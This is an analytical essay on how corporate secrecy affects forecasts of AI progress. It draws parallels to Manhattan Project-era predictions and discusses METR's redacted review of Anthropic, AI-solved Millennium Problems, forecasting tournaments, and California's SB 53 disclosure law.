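Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much credit. A company whose researchers have become much faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing for experiments, as distinct from the computing it uses to train its final models. He models progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing to the power 0.45. Quadrupling both inputs would make progress four times as fast, but quadrupling labour alone would make it only about 2.1 times as fast. On this basis, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

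Part of this disagreement is about how to divide credit between AI and computing. If Anthropic bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, some of the progress from that computing should be credited to AI. But a forecast still needs to separate the two contributions, because a company can run short of money for chips even while its AI keeps improving.

Neither writer could check METR's reasons for the 80 percent, because Anthropic had redacted them. Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the project or see the unredacted report. Like many cleared scientists on the Manhattan Project, she had to forecast without evidence that her own organisation held.

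### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because other developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

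Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the information was commercially valuable and might help competitors move faster. This is plausible, because a rival would want to know which methods are working and where the bottlenecks are. A forecaster needs the same information. In 1940, Fermi's measurement of carbon could likewise help a German physicist build a reactor or help an American official judge whether one would work.

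METR acknowledged that readers must therefore rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

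### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that level. By Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI doing the research.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading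 indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, and the company had reason to think that estimate was generous. But readers could not tell from the sentence whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97, which call for different preparations. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

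METR had also criticised the previous report, from February. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a survey of how employees used the company's models. In its original review, METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated research in a key field. Outsiders can't correct a forecast this way while a model is still internal.

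Anthropic's public position then changed quickly. In early November, it warned in an amendment to its S-1 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the safety document that accompanies a release) that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the next S-1 amendment, of 10 November, in which Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". It specified that it had not relied on observations of current models.

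Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Anthropic's announcement is therefore partly a forecast. METR had seen internal forecasts for a future model but could not describe their details. The public learned Anthropic's conclusions about models that don't exist yet, but not the numbers needed to score the prediction later.

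Sources also disagree about the date of the crossing. METR thought July was plausible, Cotra argued on 6 November that the company had already crossed, and Anthropic declared the crossing four days later, based on what it expected. Americans in the 1940s had similar trouble deciding what it meant for the Soviet Union to "have the bomb".

### A proof published in eight days

Companies can also publish very quickly. On 18 October 2026, models at OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled two other central conjectures in the same area of mathematics. By the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It published both versions on 26 October, as it described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

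OpenAI had good reasons to publish quickly. Credit for a mathematical result goes to whoever publishes it first, as Joliot's group knew when it declined to wait in 1939, and a famous proof is good publicity for the model that found it. Readers could check the proof without trusting the company, and rivals couldn't learn how to train the model from a proof about waves. An honest account of why research at Anthropic had sped up would have revealed much more to competitors.

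Companies disclose other information for other reasons. They have to publish prices because customers pay them. A company that wants to sell shares must describe its business and its risks, and it faces legal liability if it misleads investors. This may be why the most explicit statement about Anthropic's threshold appeared in a securities filing. Companies also want to impress investors and recruits, so they have less reason to publish failed experiments.

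This makes the published results a biased sample. If a company announces that its models proved one great theorem, outsiders can't tell from the proof whether the models tried ten famous problems or a thousand. The proof is conclusive evidence that AI can solve such a problem, but poor evidence of how often. Competitors also learn from the announcement that it can be done, and Ord considered that kind of knowledge one of the most valuable secrets in the nuclear case. A competitor that had doubted current methods could reach such results now has a reason to spend more on them.

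### Counting chips across a border

Computing power is harder to hide than a training method, because factories have to make the chips and satellites can photograph a large data centre's buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

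Outsiders can also make such estimates about data centers in other countries. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (6 November 2026) estimates that the Chinese company Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing per unit of energy.

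Someone who measured only the electricity supply would therefore overestimate the Chinese site's computing capacity. In an invented example, a data centre with half the power of another and chips a quarter as efficient has an eighth of its computing capacity. Epoch AI has an easier task than Bush had when he searched for German plants by their power demand during the war, because it knows which sites it is looking at and roughly what the chips can do.

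The 7 percent figure compares only two sites, so a country with many medium-sized data centres could have a larger share of the world's total capacity than its biggest site suggests. The figure also doesn't show how the capacity is used, since the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

Even a perfect count would cover only computing power, which is one of the two sources of progress in Cotra's argument. The other is better algorithms. A lab with a tenth of its rival's computing power can keep up if its methods get ten times as much out of each chip. Outsiders can estimate computing power at least roughly, but the estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic were among the evidence that METR saw and could not publish.

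## How AI forecasts by insiders and outsiders have turned out

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. The 169 participants were experts on those threats and superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament ended that October, and by mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers.

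### Four results that few expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
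| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups gave each of the four results a probability below 50 percent, so someone who had answered 50 percent every time would have beaten them both. The experts still did better than the superforecasters. On any single question, the result favours the experts' forecasts by between two and four to one. Combining all four would give about 65 to one if the questions were independent, but rapid progress in AI drove all four results, so the evidence is much weaker.

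Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. People who expect fast progress look like good forecasters whenever progress in a technology speeds up, just as those who gave early dates for the Soviet bomb did after the Soviet test in August 1949.

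Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute thinks this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than continuing the trend.

Forecasters have sometimes expected too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a benchmark on which models scored lower than forecasters expected. Epoch didn't think forecasters should change their views much because of this, since 87 percent of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

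### A panel that fell behind in eighteen days

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 experts, about 60 superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. When the survey opened, the record at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours.

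The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the increase that the panel had expected by December came in eighteen days. Until METR published its measurement, Anthropic's staff could have made a better forecast on this question because they already had the model.

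Panellists had also raised their expectations since the summer of 2025. On a scale of technological importance where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9, experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

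That question asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, so a panellist who thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a later date than her own estimate of when AGI will exist. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised an earlier report because of an error involving this kind of question.

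In the next survey, in May and June, experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Nobody will be able to score most of these longer-range forecasts for years, and in the tournament, people's short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks.

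### What company leaders predicted

Company leaders make many public predictions, and it is easy to pick the ones that suit an argument. The site AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" and grades them. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five, and three of those were company leaders' forecasts for 2025:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code.
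- Elon Musk of xAI predicted AI smarter than any human.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce.

The site graded all three as missed. (A fourth miss, about radiologists, had a deadline of 2021. The one hit was an Olympiad gold by 2025, to which the superforecasters of 2022 had given 2.3 percent.)

Three misses out of three don't show how accurate company leaders generally are, because the predictions that get attention are more extreme than most. The three forecasts also weren't equally wrong. Amodei's was early, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, and its accuracy also depended on whose code he meant. Altman's is hard to grade without deciding what counts as joining the workforce. But all three men expected too much too soon, and somebody raising money would be tempted to err in that direction.

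A forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is a fairer case because LEAP's panellists were arguing about it before anyone knew the outcome. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems and might do it within a year or a year and a half. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one.

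### Revising AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025, depicts AI overtaking human researchers within about three years. The team has kept reviewing its dates in public. One milestone the team forecasts is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The team's original model for dating this milestone relied on METR's time horizons. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the team reported that its dates had become slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them because its model and evidence had both improved.

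However, a revised date doesn't measure how accurate a forecast was. Forecasts of this milestone will be hard to score because the milestone depends on what a company would be willing to give up, which outsiders can't observe.

Other forecasters have moved their dates back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks several public figures, who mostly moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024. During 2025 only one of them, Benjamin Todd, did so. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date made it earlier. METR later assessed Anthropic and found that the company's progress had sped up after October 2025, so outsiders were still pushing their dates back at about the time the acceleration began. They changed direction within a few months, which suggests that their private evidence put insiders months ahead, though outsiders may have been reacting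 to something else.

### What people expected of AI in mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of AI forecasts because computers can check proofs and many people had recorded their expectations. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt mocked AI predictions he saw as overblown, and the discussion led to a bet. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that by August 2026 he had conceded that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

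Before the results of 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". The statement was about the present, but like Fermi's "remote possibility", it encouraged readers to think that AI would not solve such problems for a long time.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Within a week, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its models had solved a Millennium Problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The models proved that the equations can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s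 $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Problem. His announcement was four pages long, and the computer-checked proof was 17 million lines (Pagel, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, 2026).

In early December, djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI, or people with a great deal of help from it, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months, and that this was unprecedented in the history of science.

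Nobody seems to have forecast how many problems AI would solve, but several people and groups had made forecasts about AI solving a Millennium Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked its panel in August and September 2025 for the chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one. Its panellists also cited statements by Hassabis and the president of the Clay Institute. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, gave his figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The last row of the table comes from *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus.

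| Forecaster | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January 2025 | Perhaps within a year or a year and a half |
| Clay Institute president | June 2025 | "Very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" |
| LEAP experts, median | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Mayland | Late 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Metaculus, median of 17 people | After October 2024 | December 2035 |

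Hassabis's forecast came closest. OpenAI announced the proof about 20 months after his remark, and press reports had suggested that he meant the Navier-Stokes problem. But he was wrong about which company it would be.

Experts from different professions gave broadly similar forecasts in that LEAP survey, as did superforecasters and the public. The expert panel included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Individual experts differed much more than the professions did. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 10 percent or less.

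Their reasons concerned the difficulty of the problems. One mathematician pointed out that gifted teenagers solve Olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium Problem can take a whole career. Others noted that mathematicians had solved one of the seven in 25 years. These arguments were sound, but the forecast depended just as much on how quickly AI would improve, which a mathematician had no special knowledge of. The MAUD physicists were in a similar position when they forecast the cost of a factory.

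Even after AI's successes, its next step was hard to predict. Two weeks after the Navier-Stokes announcement, the mathematician Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody could tell where the field would be in two years, "or even three months". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 59 days later. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have said it was time to panic if AI solved Millennium Problems. He objects to people who now move the test to whatever AI hasn't done yet.

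### A solved problem that counts as unsolved

Some of the forecasts were low because official recognition takes time. LEAP's question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepted the solution, and the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Mayland noticed this and put the chance for 2027 almost at zero. He will probably get a nearly perfect score for that answer, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. His 40 percent for 2030 is more informative about what he thought AI could do, but the institute may not accept a solution by then either, because it took more than seven years to award its only prize so far.

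Panellists also disagreed about what "substantially assist" meant. Optimists tended to count any meaningful help, while pessimists required a contribution that people could not have made without AI. The Metaculus question was stricter still, since it required an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) links to a related Metaculus question, where the median date for anyone at all to solve the next problem was September 2031. The four-year difference between the two medians may reflect the journal requirement as much as doubts about AI.

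### Surprises that public evidence implied

Some people were surprised in 2026 by developments that anyone could have extrapolated without access to a company's secrets, such as AI's skill at forecasting. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, he reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who simply extended the lines on graphs had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

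The number of mathematical results was also less surprising than it looked. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested AI models on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom had picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent.

At a 3 percent success rate, a model given 4,000 open problems would solve 120. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63 percent of the 372, or about 234, as full solutions. It puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, so the budgets were similar. The 3 percent figure rests on only two successes, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from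 under 1 percent to about 10 percent, and the problems were different. Still, an outsider with access to the released model could have predicted a large number of results, if not the exact number.

A company's own figures could have misled the same outsider. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 percent, which would have meant 1,800 solutions out of 4,000. The October release gave 372, or about 9 percent. The earlier figure presumably came from a different set of problems, which is why a success rate is hard to use in a forecast without the list of attempts.

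### The Navier-Stokes proof and what insiders knew

The Navier-Stokes proof depended much more on private work. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof came from an unreleased model that had been in training since late August and was much better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI set the model to work on all six remaining Millennium Problems. The company started with about 100 agents and eventually ran as many as 10,000 at once. The work took about 88 hours in total and cost millions of dollars. An outsider who tested the released model for $300 a problem could not have predicted this.

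But the insiders apparently didn't expect it either. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterwards. His remark deserves some caution, because it makes the achievement sound more impressive and because a company that spends millions of dollars on an attempt must think it has some chance. If he was right, however, having the model was not enough to forecast what it would do a week later.

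OpenAI began its attempt after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the problems, and the rumour may have mattered as much as the model. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent nearly a year on related questions with Alpöge, said that OpenAI started only after it received information about their work. OpenAI said that none of its researchers or agents saw that work before it was public. Even without any details, a rumour of success could have made the attempt seem worth paying for, much as the bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to spend heavily on a bomb.

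Hassabis had also given outsiders a hint of what insiders thought possible. LEAP's more optimistic panellists often cited his remark as strong evidence, while the pessimists generally ignored it or dismissed company statements altogether. Mayland, whose figure for 2030 was twice the panel's median, called the remark the biggest factor in his forecast and said he had judged it by whether Hassabis was a serious person. The pessimists had good reason to distrust a chief executive with products to sell, but by discounting all such statements equally, they also discounted one that was nearly right.

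None of these studies isolates the value of inside access, and no published study of AI forecasts seems to. The 2022 tournament compared experts with superforecasters, and LEAP compares professions. LEAP's 57 industry panellists may have included people with access to internal models, but it did not report their forecasts separately. AI has no equivalent even of Gordin's flawed comparison of forecasts by people with more and less access to American atomic secrets. A proper test would put the same questions on the same day to people who had used an internal model and to similar people who had not.

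## How far the comparison holds, and the remedies proposed

Nobody has run that test, so people who argue about secrecy in AI often reason from the atomic bomb instead, but they draw different lessons from it. Some expect AI to surprise everyone outside the leading companies. Some want those companies to guard their secrets much more closely, and others warn that secrecy can start a race against a rival who isn't competing.

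### Arguments from the bomb

Gordin wrote about forecasts of the Soviet bomb partly for people who forecast AI. He sees a similar problem today, with many competing organisations holding private information, except that "the secrecy is corporate instead of military". He also thinks AGI is harder to forecast, because after Hiroshima the Americans were watching one country try to make one device, which they had already built themselves.

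Companies leak more than military projects do, because they have to sell products, hire people and raise money. But corporate secrecy can leave governments worse informed. Roosevelt could ask Bush for a forecast whenever he liked, and Bush could see the whole project. Officials in 2026 mostly learn about internal models when a company decides to tell them.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* builds its argument on a psychology experiment. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, since it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. He argues that no event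 will do this for AGI, because people will always be able to dispute what a new result means, so anyone who waits for experts to agree before preparing will start too late.

This argument is stronger than his examples of Fermi and Rutherford because it would hold even if some experts forecast well, as long as experts kept disagreeing until late, as physicists did about the bomb. Yudkowsky also makes a broader claim, that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. Compton's panel correctly predicted four years ahead that the bomb would be ready in 1945, and people who extended trend lines were roughly right about when AI would match the best human forecasters. But nobody could have known at the time that these were the forecasts to trust.

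Yudkowsky also found a good way to test vague forecasts, which is to ask forecasters to be more specific, as Rabi did when he asked Fermi what he meant by "remote". Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, several of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One said AI would not reach 80 or 90 percent on a set of language puzzles where it had recently scored between 50 and 60. A few months later a new method raised the record, though not to 80 percent.

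The warning about races starts from the Allies' mistaken fear that Germany was ahead. American intelligence later made a similar mistake about long-range missiles. In 1958 it thought the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred by 1961. In 1961 it estimated that the Soviet Union had four, when the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the supposed missile gap at the RAND Corporation, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that his security clearances had been his "undoing". The warning implies that people who fear a rival's AI project should find out how serious it is before they hurry.

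That is good advice, but it applies better to governments than to companies. AI companies compete openly by selling their models, whereas a secret government programme would be much harder to see. Ord is surprised that Britain and the United States apparently spied so little on the German project, given how hard they worked to sabotage its heavy water. However, better information might not have stopped the Americans. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos after learning, in late 1944, that Germany had no bomb project. People can also underestimate a rival's progress, as the CIA did with the Soviet bomb.

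Ord expects, based on Soviet spying, that even an AI lab as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, so a leading lab could not count on spare time for safety research at the end. He acknowledges the main objection, which is that only the Soviets spied so successfully, with unusual help from communist sympathisers abroad. He also warns that AI, unlike the bomb, is not itself a weapon, and that the world is not on the brink of total war.

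Even if Ord is right about leaks, they do little for public forecasts, because a secret that reaches a rival's spies can still be kept from voters and forecasters. Moscow had a summary of the MAUD findings in September 1941, but the American public didn't learn about the bomb until August 1945.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants much tighter security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he presents the graphite story as a narrow escape, arguing that Fermi's silence led Germany to choose heavy water and so "doomed" its bomb effort. This overstates the effect of Fermi's silence, because German army reviewers learned about the boron anyway and still had no source of graphite pure enough.

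His economic argument doesn't depend on the graphite example. He estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year, so a rival two years behind on methods would need about ten times as much computing to keep up. He thinks companies can protect these secrets, since perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. He points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. This is a serious case for better security, but he also wants rigid limits on what each employee can see, which would leave fewer people inside a company able to forecast well.

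Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. The later deadline passed in mid-2026, but the forecast is nearly impossible to score because he didn't specify the breakthroughs and a successful theft would probably stay secret. A strong Chinese model wouldn't prove theft, since it could also come from published papers or independent work. Goldman (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Aschenbrenner has since based a $1.5 billion hedge fund on his predictions. He therefore has a financial stake in them, which is a reason to check his evidence carefully.

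### What makes AI easier or harder to forecast

Anyone can pay to use a recent AI model and see much of what AI can already do. Outsiders in 1943 could not test an atomic bomb in this way, and governments in the 1940s struggled to find out whether one would work at all. The public's information about AI is somewhat out of date, and more so in some places than others. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 report from the research centre GovAI, notes that companies have sometimes released new models late in the EU and UK, or not at all.

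Gradual progress also helps, but mainly with short-range forecasts. Fermi's group could watch *k* climb towards 1, the value a reactor needed. AI researchers have many scores that rise in a similar way, and most of these are public. But nobody knows which score would indicate AGI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A forecaster can therefore extend a trend to next year's score fairly safely and still have little idea when AGI will arrive. If AI speeds up AI research, the trend will also become less reliable.

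AI researchers can also change employers and take what they know with them, which scientists on the Manhattan Project could hardly do. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had emailed nearly every author of a Google paper on the Gemini models to recruit them. He also complains that researchers talk too freely at parties in San Francisco. Recruitment and loose talk spread knowledge between companies faster than they inform the public, who get rumours. These can be valuable, like the one that prompted OpenAI to work on the Millennium Problems, or worthless, like Szilard's story of a German chain reaction.

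AI companies advertise their best results, whereas the Manhattan Project hid its own. This makes AI easier to forecast when outsiders can check the claims. When they can't, the claims may be exaggerated, as Soviet boasts about the bomb were. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Molotov, hinted that the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret", 21 months before the first Soviet test. Gordin explains that the Soviets wanted to seem to have a bomb because this might deter an American attack. After the test they had a reason to keep quiet, since they did not yet have a stockpile. An AI company can be tempted to exaggerate too, but customers can try its products and mathematicians can check its proofs.

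The lack of an agreed event makes AI much harder to forecast. A nuclear explosion either happens or doesn't, though people were still vague about what it meant to "have the bomb". For AGI, even a small change of wording can shift the forecast by decades. Yudkowsky cites a 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. One group, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave even odds within 44 years. A separate group, asked the same question about every occupation, gave even odds within 121 years. One reader of the essay suggested that this was partly because the second group had first dated the automation of several increasingly difficult jobs and may have felt obliged to put "all occupations" later still.

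### What secrecy protects

Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this evidence. A company that spends billions of dollars on a method will struggle to earn the money back if competitors can copy it for nothing, and a hostile government could use the method too. Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would not. But if Ord is right about leaks, nobody should rely on keeping the longer lead.

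These reasons are strongest for training methods and for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They are weaker for the dates and rates that forecasters mostly need. No competitor can build a model from the statement that Anthropic's research is moving twice as fast, but the statement still has some value to them because it suggests that using AI for research works and is worth spending more on.

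In 1945 the American government had to decide what it could publish about the bomb. According to Ord, Groves commissioned the Smyth Report because he knew that scientists would soon leave the project and talk. The report showed them clearly what they could discuss by covering reactors and isotope separation but leaving out implosion. It came too late to help anyone forecast the first bomb. Publishing beforehand is harder, because competitors can still act on what they read.

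### What the new laws disclose

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is the most detailed attempt so far to make AI companies share what they know. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

| Information | Who receives it | What the public sees |
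|---|---|---|
| The company's plan for managing catastrophic risks | Everyone | The plan, with any redactions |
| Risk assessments of a new model | Everyone, by the time of release | Summaries, with any redactions |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Nothing |
| Critical safety incidents | The same office, within 15 days | Anonymous yearly totals from 2027 |

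The third row covers internal models, which outsiders know least about, and it is the only row in which the public gets nothing. State officials get little. A company must send them a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company doesn't have to report how capable its internal models are, how fast its research is going or what it expects next year. Officials must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

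The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This should discourage lies, but an accurate statement can still leave out what a forecaster needs, as "not yet by a factor of 2" did. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with $131 billion on hand.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, but legislators dropped the requirement from the final text. California has since adopted laws that the governor's office describes as the country's first standards for independent AI audits, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. An audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan would make the company's statements more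 trustworthy, though it wouldn't necessarily reveal the pace of research.

New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois take a similar approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports, and calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Safety plans and incident reports help forecasters only indirectly. An incident shows what a model could do on one occasion, usually some time after the model was built.

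The EU's AI Act requires companies to make certain disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California requires them to publish, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to describing how they intend their models to behave, according to a March 2026 brief by Alan Chan for GovAI. These descriptions would help a regulator notice when a model misbehaves, but they would be of little help in predicting when more capable models will arrive.

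In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to avoid both regulating AI too early, which may leave governments stuck with bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under the law, California is first collecting evidence. Ziosi and colleagues think the state will need stronger evaluators and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Finding people to do this may be difficult. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives the companies' filings, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

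### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor with access inside a company, can look at evidence that these laws don't cover. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require what it calls narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

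Bank examiners work for regulators, who can demand documents, whereas METR has access to Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even so, the public learned more about the pace of research inside a frontier lab from METR's November report than it is likely to learn from any filing under SB 53.

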